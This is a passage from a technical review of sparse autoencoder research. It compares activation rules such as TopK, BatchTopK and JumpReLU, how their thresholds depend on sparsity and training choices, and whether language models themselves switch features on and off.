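Competition can also keep a latent from ever becoming active. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes latents that follow the same pattern as a stronger group but with smaller amplitude. Because both groups peak together, the weaker latents never outrank the stronger ones. In an untrained SAE for Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences, the latents that were sometimes in the top 64 had 2.9 times the median variance of those that never were. A latent that is never selected gets no gradient from the main reconstruction error,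 so training cannot easily make it active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* therefore added a second loss that trains inactive latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss.

### Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold

If TopK's moving threshold were essential, a trained TopK SAE should get worse when a fixed threshold replaces it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested this by changing only the activation function after training. One version kept a different number of latents per token, and the other used JumpReLU with a single threshold for all latents. The paper compared their reconstruction error at equal L0.

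TopK and the fixed threshold had the same error when L0 was below the k used in training, but the fixed threshold did worse when L0 was above it. TopK's error kept falling slightly beyond the training k, then rose substantially at higher values. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting to k.

Training for two values of k at once, with the loss L(k) + L(4k)/8, gave the two versions nearly the same error throughout, but made reconstruction at k itself slightly worse. A plausible explanation for the original difference is that ordinary TopK training never uses the pre-activations below the cut-off, so nothing makes them accurate.

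The agreement at low L0 is in average error, so the two versions could still activate different latents on particular tokens. The small improvement just beyond k suggests that some latents TopK sets to zero contain useful information. In 2013, Makhzani and Frey similarly found that keeping somewhat more than k units after training slightly improved image classification.

### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed the limit from k latents per token to an average of k. The SAE keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens.

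If the three French texts form a batch with k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the six largest of the nine values: 2.0 three times, 1.4, and 0.9 twice. The French and food latents are on for the restaurant review, all three latents are on for the lawsuit review, and only the French latent is on for the weather report. This corrects both of TopK's errors while using two latents per text on average.

However, the code for a text now depends on which other texts are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues avoid this after training by using a fixed threshold:

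θ = average over batches of the smallest positive activation that survives

If the French batch contributed 0.9 and a second batch contributed 0.7, θ would be 0.8. The SAE then works as a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents, so a new concept can no longer turn off a latent whose pre-activation stays the same. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same two-stage procedure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as the standard form of BatchTopK.

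The earlier post *BatchTopK* reported that the fixed threshold performed slightly better than selecting within each batch. It explained that the batch cut-off is a noisier version of the same threshold.

They also found that replacing TopK with BatchTopK after training, or the reverse, worked poorly. This seems to conflict with the agreement between TopK and a fixed threshold, since BatchTopK is close to a fixed threshold. The results may differ because they made the swap at the training k, where the two curves in the other experiment begin to separate. They warned that their results came from a single set of runs.

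BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, however, JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less than BatchTopK did, except at k = 16. The number of latents BatchTopK activated per token ranged from one to more than 80, with the low counts mostly on the beginning-of-sequence token.

A quota still determines the threshold. An SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 32 keeps the largest 0.26% of pre-activations, whether or not a gap separates present from absent concepts at that point. Stępień and colleagues call the resulting variation between tokens "largely incidental" because several high activations may be redundant. Their SAE uses a small network to predict k for each input, and *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets k from an estimate of the text's complexity. Both then apply TopK, so latents still compete within each token.

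Latents also compete with each other during BatchTopK training. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which rare but very strong activations crowd out weaker, more informative ones. Their alternative first selects a pool of latents using statistics from the whole batch, then applies BatchTopK within that pool. On the small model Pythia-160M, some versions detected labelled concepts better than BatchTopK, but BatchTopK reconstructed best. The evidence for the lottery is weak. In a synthetic test designed to produce it, BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, while the proposed alternatives trained poorly. Restricting the pool could also exclude latents for rare concepts.

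### Shared and separate cut-offs

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) describes these rules as ways to allocate a limited number of activations. In a grid with a row for each token in a batch and a column for each latent, TopK keeps the k largest entries in every row. Mutual Choice keeps the largest entries anywhere in the grid, much like BatchTopK. Feature Choice keeps the m largest entries in every column, so each latent is active on m tokens.

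Feature Choice prevents latents from becoming permanently inactive, but it fixes how often each one is active. With m = 2, the law latent in the French batch would be active on the lawsuit review at 1.4 and also on the original review at 0.3, even though the 0.3 is only interference. Ayonrinde gave common latents a larger m than rare ones, which worked much better than giving every latent the same m. The earlier *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) also selected each unit's strongest examples in a batch, but removed the limit after training.

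| Rule | Cut-off applies to | What can turn off a latent whose pre-activation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | All latents, for one token | Stronger latents on the same token |
| BatchTopK in training, Mutual Choice | All latents, for one batch | Stronger activations anywhere in the batch |
| BatchTopK after training | All latents and tokens | Nothing |
| Feature Choice | One latent, for one batch | Stronger activations of the same latent on other tokens |
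| JumpReLU after training | One latent, for all tokens | Nothing |

In the ideal case where directions don't overlap, BatchTopK and JumpReLU turn on the same features. Keeping the largest activations then gives the lowest reconstruction error for the number of activations allowed. The resulting cut-off θ is the one JumpReLU would learn with a sparsity penalty of λ = θ², so choosing k sets λ indirectly.

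When some latents pick up more interference than others, a JumpReLU SAE can raise the threshold for just those latents, but a BatchTopK SAE has to lower their encoder constants, which brings back shrinkage. Ayonrinde adds that TopK and BatchTopK compare activations across latents whose typical strengths may differ. All three designs use activation size as a measure of importance, so they can miss a weak activation that is important in its context.

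## How much do the thresholds depend on training choices?

If a latent's cut-off marks a boundary in the model, it should stay in about the same place when researchers train the SAE differently. But the sparsity setting, the number of latents, the activation function and even the random seed can all change which latents an SAE learns and when they turn on. The main counter-evidence is the earlier result that JumpReLU SAEs on artificial data reach nearly the same L0 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients.

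### Artificial data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the effect of L0 using artificial data, where they knew the true features. Their smallest dataset has five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so a correct SAE has an L0 of 2. The first feature tends to appear together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. When they started an SAE at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each came to include part of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those four latents came to include a negative component of its direction.

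This kind of mixing also changes when a latent turns on. Suppose a latent for French poetry has the direction 0.98 × (French poetry) − 0.2 × (Harry Potter), because the two topics rarely appear together. A text with French poetry at strength 2 gives a pre-activation of 1.96. If the text also mentions Harry Potter at strength 3, the pre-activation falls to 1.36. With a threshold of 1.5, the latent turns off even though the strength of French poetry is the same.

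The researchers repeated the experiment on the 50-feature data described earlier, where the true L0 is 11:

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes several features, and the latents for common features are the worst |
| 11 | The latents match the true features |
| 18 | Many latents are correct, but others mix features |

So a wrong L0 changes a latent's direction as well as its cut-off, and the latent then measures something different.

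### Why the wrong features give a lower error

To find the cause, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE directly from the 50 true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned the wrong features at the same L0. Training minimises this error, so it moves the SAE away from the true features.

A two-feature example from their proof shows how this happens. Both features have strength 1. Feature A appears alone 40% of the time, both features appear together 40% of the time, and neither appears in the remaining 20%. The SAE can use only one latent at a time.

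| Direction of the first latent | Error when A is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A and B mixed 60:40 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong on every text that contains A, but it avoids losing B completely when both are present.

They also proved that, with any number of features, the correct solution is not even a local minimum if some inputs contain more features than the SAE can activate. The proof leaves out the SAE's added constants, and its formula predicts a positive mixture whenever two features appear together. But in the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The constants probably explain the difference, since they can make up for the average amount of a missing feature, so that mixing helps only when features are correlated.

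This result also makes the usual comparisons between SAE designs less reliable, because they measure reconstruction at equal L0. If that L0 is too low, a correct SAE can score worse on reconstruction than an incorrect one.

The features an SAE learns depend on how L0 changes during training, as well as on its final value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs that both finished with the correct L0 of 11. The SAE whose L0 started at 20 and decreased learned the correct features. When L0 instead started at 2 and increased, many latents were still wrong at the end of training.

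The correct L0 also depends on the size of the SAE, so an L0 that is right for one SAE can be too high for a smaller one trained on the same data. An SAE with 25 latents cannot represent all 50 features, so it should ideally learn the 25 most common ones, of which 7.6 are present on average. SAEs of this size had the cleanest latents near an L0 of 7.6, though some mixing remained.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

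Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers measured mixing indirectly. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions should overlap more. On the artificial data, the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0. On Llama, the overlap had a clear minimum. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but stayed nearly flat over a long range above that. In both models, the sharp rise began just below an L0 of about 200, where sparse probing also worked best. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

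Two different measures agree, which is good evidence that a very low L0 damages the latents, but weaker evidence about whether an L0 of 200 puts the cut-offs in the right places. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that this version of sparse probing was the most reliable benchmark in the audit, but that it penalizes a latent only slightly for turning on too often, because each probe learns its own cut-off for the latents it uses.

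Chanin trained SAEs on artificial data with L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, the JumpReLU and BatchTopK latents matched the true feature directions about as well or slightly better, but they became less accurate at indicating whether a feature was present. The best L0 for learning directions can therefore be too high for detecting when a feature is present.

*SynthSAEBench*, the source of that artificial data, also shows why an unstable cut-off does not prove that the model lacks a boundary. Its features do have a boundary, since each is either absent or present, usually at a strength between 4 and 5. Supervised probes, with a cut-off tuned for each feature, detected them with an average F1 score of 0.97, but the best SAE reached only about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) At higher L0, the SAEs found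 more of the real cases but also made more false detections, and they did not come close to the probes at any L0.

### One L0 can be too high and too low

A single L0 sets the average for the whole SAE, but latents can need different cut-offs. Consider two latents in a BatchTopK SAE, which has one threshold for all latents:

| Latent | Pre-activation from interference | Pre-activation when the concept is present | Suitable thresholds |
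|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 0.5 | 2 or more | 0.5 to 2 |
| B | Up to 3 | 6 or more | 3 to 6 |

With a shared threshold of 4, latent B works but latent A misses its concept at strengths between 2 and 4. Lowering the threshold to 1 fixes A but makes B respond to interference as well. Increasing k lowers the threshold, so A misses less of its concept and B responds to more interference. At an intermediate threshold of 2.5, A still misses its concept at strengths between 2 and 2.5, and B still responds to some interference.

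Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this problem on layer 12 of Gemma when they projected activation vectors onto the decoder directions. A latent that contains parts of many features should have sizeable projections on unrelated text, which widens the distribution of projections around zero. The distribution was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750, the part around zero was even narrower than at 200, but there was also a large hump of projections above 10. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. This is a plausible reading of the graph, but they did not identify the two groups of latents to check it.

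JumpReLU can give A and B different thresholds, which is the suspected reason for its better probing results at high L0.

### Why raw thresholds are not comparable

The same researchers measured the thresholds directly. BatchTopK's threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected, because a lower threshold lets more latents turn on. JumpReLU's thresholds were much lower than BatchTopK's, but they rose with L0 and became more varied.

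A rising threshold seems to contradict a rising L0, but the encoder's constants were rising too. A latent is on when w · x + b > θ, which is the same as:

w · x > θ − b

The cut-off on the projection is therefore θ − b, not θ. If b rises from −1 to −0.4 while θ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the threshold doubles, but the projection needed to turn the latent on falls from 1.2 to 0.8. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that JumpReLU's thresholds rise to offset part of the change in the constants.

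They also found that the constants varied much more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs, which fits the example above. Lowering latent B's constant by 2 changes its suitable range to 1 to 4, so a shared threshold of 1.5 works for both latents. However, it also reduces B's output by 2, which is the shrinkage described earlier.

Thresholds are also hard to compare between recipes because they depend on the scale of the activation vectors, which differs. Under Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe, even a single latent has no fixed scale, because doubling its encoder weights, constant and threshold while halving its decoder direction changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss. A threshold of 3 in one SAE and 0.3 in another might therefore correspond to the same behaviour. A fair comparison would match latents across SAEs and check whether they turn on for the same tokens.

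Thresholds within one SAE are safer to compare if all its decoder directions have the same length, as in *Gemma Scope*. For one of these SAEs, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with about 16,000 latents, Chanin reports thresholds from 2.59 to 16.76, with a mean of 3.13. Because the mean is close to the minimum, at least 79% of the latents must have thresholds below 5.18, twice the minimum.

In the ideal case derived earlier, every threshold equals √λ, whatever the concept. The cluster near the bottom of the range resembles this case, which suggests that the shared sparsity penalty sets most of the thresholds. Interference may explain the few high ones. If √λ is 2.59, the earlier formula for interference gives a threshold of 16.76 when only 51% of the activations at the threshold are real. Alternatively, those latents may represent concepts that are always strong, with thresholds that stopped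 somewhere in a wide gap. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the range and mean.

### Adding noise before the cut-off

If most pre-activations are far from their thresholds, a small random change should rarely turn a latent on or off. The noise experiments in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* test this. They used a one-layer language model and SAEs with 2,048 latents, with noise present in both training and testing.

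The JumpReLU versions had a target L0 of 256. The researchers ran each token through the trained SAE twice, with different noise, and divided the number of latents active both times by the number active at least once. A score of 1 means that the noise did not change which latents were active.

| Initial noise (standard deviation) | L0 | Agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 122 | 0.26 |
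| 0.37 | 203 | 0.32 |
| 0.22 | 331 | 0.55 |
| 0.14 | 268 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 270 | 0.71 |

Without noise, L0 was also 270. With the same model and target, the noise level alone changed L0 by a factor of almost three. At the two highest noise levels, the thresholds lagged behind, as described earlier.

The last two rows may be more informative about boundaries. Reducing the initial noise from 0.14 to 0.05 left the agreement near 0.7, a level at which about one in six active latents changes between runs. Many pre-activations must therefore have been close to their thresholds, relative to the noise. However, the SAEs could adjust their own noise during training, so the actual noise levels may have differed less. They were also trained with noise from the start, and an ordinary SAE's pre-activations might be further from the thresholds.

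TopK was far less stable, with agreement between 0.08 and 0.29, compared with 0.07 for random selection. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the gap between the smallest selected pre-activation and the largest rejected one was typically 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than the weakest noise.

This tiny gap shows that TopK's cutoff falls in a crowded part of the ranking. With 2,048 latents, some will nearly always be close together, and these SAEs made crowding more likely by activating an eighth of their latents on each token, much more than usual. The gap does not show that the underlying concepts are continuous, because it compares *different latents* on the same token. A boundary for one concept would appear as a gap between *different tokens* for the same latent.

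### Changing only the random seed

The random values an SAE starts from affect which features it learns, even when every training setting is fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared in SAEs with different random seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

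*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports less pessimistic results. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most latents reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions.

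Together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in each SAE, so they were not pure noise. But different seeds divided that space into different directions. The position of the threshold matters less for these latents, because the direction it applies to depends on the seed.

The experiment does not show whether the stable latents' thresholds depend on training choices. Gerasimov and colleagues counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Two matching latents can therefore have quite different pre-activations for the same token.

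Sparsity affects this kind of stability too. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that latents became more reproducible with more training data when k was 64 or 128, but that reproducibility stayed near zero throughout at k = 256. This seems to conflict with the advice to raise L0 to about 200, although the best value may differ between models. Both findings could also be true, because a probe can combine whichever latents cover the relevant part of the space, so it can work well even if another seed would have produced different latents.

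### When the sparsity coefficient hardly matters

The best evidence that thresholds can follow a real boundary is the plateau described earlier, where JumpReLU's L0 stayed near the true value on the 50-feature data. Two hypothetical concepts show why a plateau matters. When present, the first has a strength spread evenly from 0 to 5, and the second always has a strength between 4 and 6. Both have the ideal threshold of √λ.

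| λ | Threshold | Share of the first concept's occurrences detected | Share of the second concept's occurrences detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 60% | 100% |
| 9 | 3 | 40% | 100% |

Changing λ by a factor of nine halves the detection rate for the graded concept but doesn't change the rate for the other concept. Researchers can look for such a plateau without labels.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted L0 against λ only for artificial data. They suspect that individual thresholds also stay near their correct values on Gemma. The growing variety of thresholds is consistent with this, but a plateau for each latent would be more direct evidence.

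Some training methods would hide such a plateau. *SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that adjusts λ until L0 reaches a chosen target, because the relation between λ and L0 is nonlinear and differs between models. If a text typically contains 30 clearly present features and the target is 15, the controller raises λ until the thresholds cross the gaps and start to remove real features. The target penalty in the noise experiments and in Gemma Scope 2 similarly pushes L0 toward a target. The L0 of these SAEs mostly reflects the target, so it cannot show whether the model's features have a natural boundary.

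## Does the model itself switch features on and off?

Neural networks often respond very little to a small change in their activations and much more to a larger one, sometimes with a sudden jump in between. These jumps appear in the model's own output, so an SAE does not create them. But the clearest jumps come from experiments that changed many features at once, and none of the experiments below shows a jump at an SAE's threshold.

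### Two tests for a real switch

A concept could be all-or-nothing in how the model represents it, meaning that across many tokens its strength is either near zero or clearly positive. It could also be all-or-nothing in how later layers use it, meaning that the model's behaviour changes abruptly as the strength rises smoothly. For example, a model might represent its confidence that a text is French on a continuous scale, but start answering in French only when that confidence passes a certain point.

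To test the representation, you need a histogram of pre-activations, because the nonzero outputs have a gap either way. With a JumpReLU threshold of 2, the two hypothetical concepts from the previous section give:

| Strength of the concept | Nonzero outputs | Pre-activations between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 5 | 2 to 5 | As common as any others |
| Either 0 or between 4 and 6 | 4 to 6 | None |

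Only the second concept has a gap in the model.

Interference can also hide a real gap. In the Gated SAE toy model from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the histogram of pre-activations has two peaks when the concept is present half of the time. When the concept is present only 10% of the time, interference covers the smaller peak. A single peak is therefore weak evidence that a concept is graded.

Researchers test how later layers use a concept by changing the activation vector along one direction in small steps and recording how the model responds. Even if the direction comes from an SAE, the test measures the model's own response.

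### Why a network would ignore weak signals

Superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect some switching. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) puts the typical interference at roughly √(k/d) when k features are active in d dimensions. With 100 active features of strength 1 and 4,096 dimensions, the projection onto an absent feature is off by about 0.16. If every layer computed new features from such values without removing the interference, the errors would grow from layer to layer.

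A neuron can remove small errors with its nonlinearity. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a − 0.5) turns an interference value of 0.16 into 0 and an active feature's value of 1 into 0.5. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses this step in a network that computes whether pairs of features are both present. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) adds layers that round each value to −1, 0 or 1.

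Rounding fails when interference exceeds 0.5. If interference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.16, this happens for about 14 of every 10,000 absent features. A wider margin would reduce these errors but remove more weak signals, and a real feature at strength 0.3 already rounds to zero.

This argument implies that weak signals have no effect on the model, but it doesn't imply that the effect jumps when a signal passes the cut-off. The output of ReLU(a − 0.5), for example, rises gradually from zero once a exceeds 0.5. The argument also doesn't imply that the model's cut-off matches the SAE's. The sparsity penalty largely determines an SAE's threshold, while the model's cut-off depends on the biases of its neurons. Several neurons with different biases can take the same feature as input, so the feature may not have a single cut-off.

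It is also unclear how often trained networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute about a network with 50 neurons trained to compute 100 sparse features. One group argued that the network mostly exploited a term that mixes the features, and another found that a different training loss produced genuine computation in superposition.

### What two theories of "atoms" assume

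Two 2026 papers propose that representations consist of basic units called atoms. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, treat thresholds as noise filters. They prove that an SAE with the right directions can identify the active atoms if its threshold θ is above the worst possible interference and below the weakest real signal. For atoms with positive strengths, the condition is:

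εK s_max ≤ θ < s_min − ε(K − 1) s_max

Here K is the largest number of active atoms, ε is the largest overlap between two directions, and s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest values an active atom can have. With K = 10, ε = 0.01 and s_max = 5, θ must be at least 0.5 and less than s_min − 0.45. If s_min is 2, any threshold from 0.5 up to 1.55 works. If s_min is 0.9, no threshold is guaranteed to work.

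The theorem therefore assumes a gap between absent and present features. Its claim that the SAE reconstructs the vector exactly seems too strong when directions overlap, because the values that pass the threshold still contain interference.

Hu and colleagues also scored SAEs for "stability", which combines the overlap between directions with the number of active latents. On Gemma 2 2B with Wikipedia text, JumpReLU SAEs scored 98 out of 100, ReLU SAEs 86 and TopK SAEs 39. This supports JumpReLU as a way to find distinguishable directions. But the score does not use how pre-activations are distributed near the threshold, so it can't show whether the model itself switches features on and off there.

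The atomic-features study by Peng and colleagues does not rely on two-state features either. In its theory, an atom is a direction that the model uses consistently, at many different strengths. The first theorem proves that a sparse description in terms of atoms is unique if the atoms' strengths vary enough. If every atom's strength were either 0 or 1, each group of atoms would produce only a finite number of combinations, and the theorem would not apply.

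In that study's experiments, SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in data. This stability is evidence that some features belong to the model, but it does not show whether the model switches them on and off.

### Plateaus in language models

The clearest jumps appear in experiments on the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated this vector towards random directions near the start of GPT-2. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. There was no such plateau when the starting vector was itself drawn at random.

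Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the residual stream vector in small steps from its value for one prompt to its value for another. For the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output of the small model Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

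They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Untrained models changed almost linearly, so the jumps come from training.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the source of the jumps in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper with each layer. Each layer's neurons are in its MLP block. Holding the outputs of these blocks fixed removed the plateaus completely, while fixing the attention outputs had little effect. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau at all.

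None of these three experiments used an SAE, so the jumps come from the models themselves. However, each jump involves many features rather than a single feature switching on or off. Heimersheim and Mendel estimated that two activation vectors differ in a couple of hundred features, and Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of neurons changed sign while the output crossed one boundary. Because the jump builds up over many layers, a concept's strength could still vary smoothly at the layer where the SAE is applied.

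The link to superposition is also uncertain. A commenter on the GPT-2 report argued that plateaus would appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents concepts linearly, with or without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that superposition was not needed to explain the results, but still thought that some kind of error correction was.

SAEs do not fully capture whatever produces the plateaus. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activation vectors from SAE latents and found that these vectors lacked the plateaus that surround real activations (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*).

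Gemma matters here because many public JumpReLU SAEs are trained on it. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but called Gemma "a notable exception". A 2026 experiment using a different method did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

### One direction at a time

In that experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026) tested whether a model responds differently to the directions of individual features than to other directions. They rotated the activation vector at layer 2 and measured the resulting change near the end of the model. For each direction, they recorded how far they had to rotate the vector for that change to reach a set level. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions.

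Suppose that each feature has its own hard threshold, and a push of size 1 along either direction reaches it. A push of size 1 split equally between the two directions moves only 0.71 along each, so it reaches neither threshold. The push has to grow to 1.41. If the model responds only to the total size of a push, a size of 1 is enough. The researchers describe the range between these cases with an exponent p:

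(push along A / push needed for A alone)ᵖ + (push along B / push needed for B alone)ᵖ = 1

When p is 2, only the total size matters. As p approaches infinity, the features behave as if they had independent hard thresholds. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Directions | Average p | Extra push needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.03 | Under 1% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 4% |
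| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 6% |
| True features in a toy model | 3 to 3.4 | 12% to 15% |
| Independent hard thresholds | Infinite | 41% |

The matched prompts differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The SAE latents were the 33 most active in a Gemma Scope SAE. Gemma-2-9B treated both sets of directions differently from other directions, and the result for matched prompts also held in five other models. This supports the idea that models filter out generic disturbances more than changes along feature directions.

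But 4% is much closer to no threshold than to a hard one. The true value could be higher, because the tested directions may only roughly match the model's features. In the toy model, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave a p of only 2.3 to 2.6. The toy model's features were binary, though, so this result may not apply to graded features.

The exponent also describes how two directions combine, not how suddenly the model responds along a single direction. Because the researchers chose the response level, the size of the push needed to reach it cannot be compared with an SAE threshold.

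Results like these also depend on how the SAE was trained. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had a greater effect on the model's output. Depending on the SAE, latents affected the output more or less than a baseline direction did.

Within a single layer, most responses look gradual. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changed one latent before an MLP block in the small model Pythia-410m and measured another latent after it. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the slope at the starting point predicted almost exactly how the second latent changed when the first was lowered by 1. Many of the nonlinear cases had the shape of a JumpReLU, but the SAEs used TopK, which can itself make a latent drop suddenly to zero.

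This result fits the finding that plateaus build up over many layers. It does not rule out a switch at low strengths, because the first latent's median value was 2.5, so lowering it by 1 usually leaves it well above zero. The special training of these SAEs also made the responses more linear than they would be with ordinary SAEs.

Steering experiments, which add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, also don't show a simple on-off switch. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of a personality trait rose with steering strength, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then declined, while the text became less coherent. These results are averages over many questions, so individual answers could still have changed suddenly.

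### Jumps in a 3D reconstruction model

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that a model's own features are discrete. They studied Dora-VAE, which encodes a 3D object as a set of short vectors and reconstructs the shape from them. Using a BatchTopK SAE with 512 latents and k = 8, they selected 16 latents for each of 53,000 objects. They then removed each latent's contribution in steps of 5% and measured the squared error of the reconstructed shape.

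Across 848,000 such removals, the error typically stayed low at first, rose quickly and then levelled off. This S-shape was sharper for latents whose removal did more damage. For these latents, the error usually reached half of its final increase at about 50% removal. In the example images, parts of an object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across.

The SAE's cut-off did not cause the S-shape, because the researchers computed each latent's value once, scaled it smoothly and used Dora-VAE's own decoder to produce the result. Part of the shape would appear even without a switch, because squared error grows slowly at first. With a linear decoder and an accurate starting reconstruction, removing half of a latent would cause a quarter of the error caused by removing all of it. But that curve would be steepest at the end, whereas the measured curves flattened, so the decoder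 responds nonlinearly.

The nonlinearity may come from the task rather than from the features. The decoder predicts whether each point in space is filled, which is close to a yes-or-no question. A smooth change inside the model could therefore produce a sudden change in the shape.

The position of the jump also does not tell us where the model's cut-off is. Suppose that the decoder switches when a latent's strength falls to 2, and that the SAE's threshold is 1:

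| Starting strength | Removal at which the decoder switches | Removal at which the latent reaches the SAE's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 75% | 87.5% |

If the model had a fixed cut-off, a latent would switch at 50% of its starting strength only if it started at twice the cut-off. The cluster of switching points near 50% could mean that most high-impact latents start at similar strengths, or that the switching point depends on the starting strength. Miao and colleagues reported the switching point as a share of the starting strength, so it can't be compared with the SAE's threshold.

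For low-impact latents, the switching points clustered on both sides of 50%. The researchers suggest that the model moves interference onto less important features, but they also checked whether a bias in the SAE could explain the pattern. A latent's impact explained about 19% of the variation in its switching point, while its average strength explained at most 6% and its frequency at most 3%. These results make two simple kinds of SAE bias less likely as explanations, but leave most of the variation unexplained.

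The claim that the model *represents* position in discrete states is weaker, because it relies on the SAE's outputs. Most latents were active in stripes along one axis, such as a band near the top of an object. A sparse SAE might produce such stripes even if the model represents position continuously.

The features also varied between SAEs. The researchers trained ten SAEs on different subsets of the data and measured the average similarity of their matched features. It was 0.42 for SAEs with 256 latents, 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. The researchers suspect that there are many ways to divide up positions. We would expect this variation if the boundaries came from the SAE rather than the model.

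### Replacing strengths with zeros and ones

If a model uses only whether a feature is present, giving every active feature the same strength should not worsen the model's predictions. Quirke and colleagues tested this with the binary SAEs described earlier and with binary transcoders, similar networks that predict an MLP block's output from its input. When they inserted these into the small language model SmolLM2-135M, its predictions were worse than with the graded versions.

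The binary versions were still good at classifying texts. After fine-tuning, binary transcoders beat graded ones at three of the four layers tested. Knowing which latents are active can therefore be enough to predict a label, even though the model also depends on how strongly they activate.

An older result from computer vision shows the same difference. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) replaced every positive response in an image network with 1. A linear classifier trained on the results lost little accuracy, so a new classifier could learn from the binary values, but the test didn't measure whether the original network could work with them.

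Unlike Quirke and colleagues, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant increase in reconstruction error from using binary units. But several binary units can together represent a graded quantity, as binary digits represent a number, so this result does not show that the model's features have only two states.

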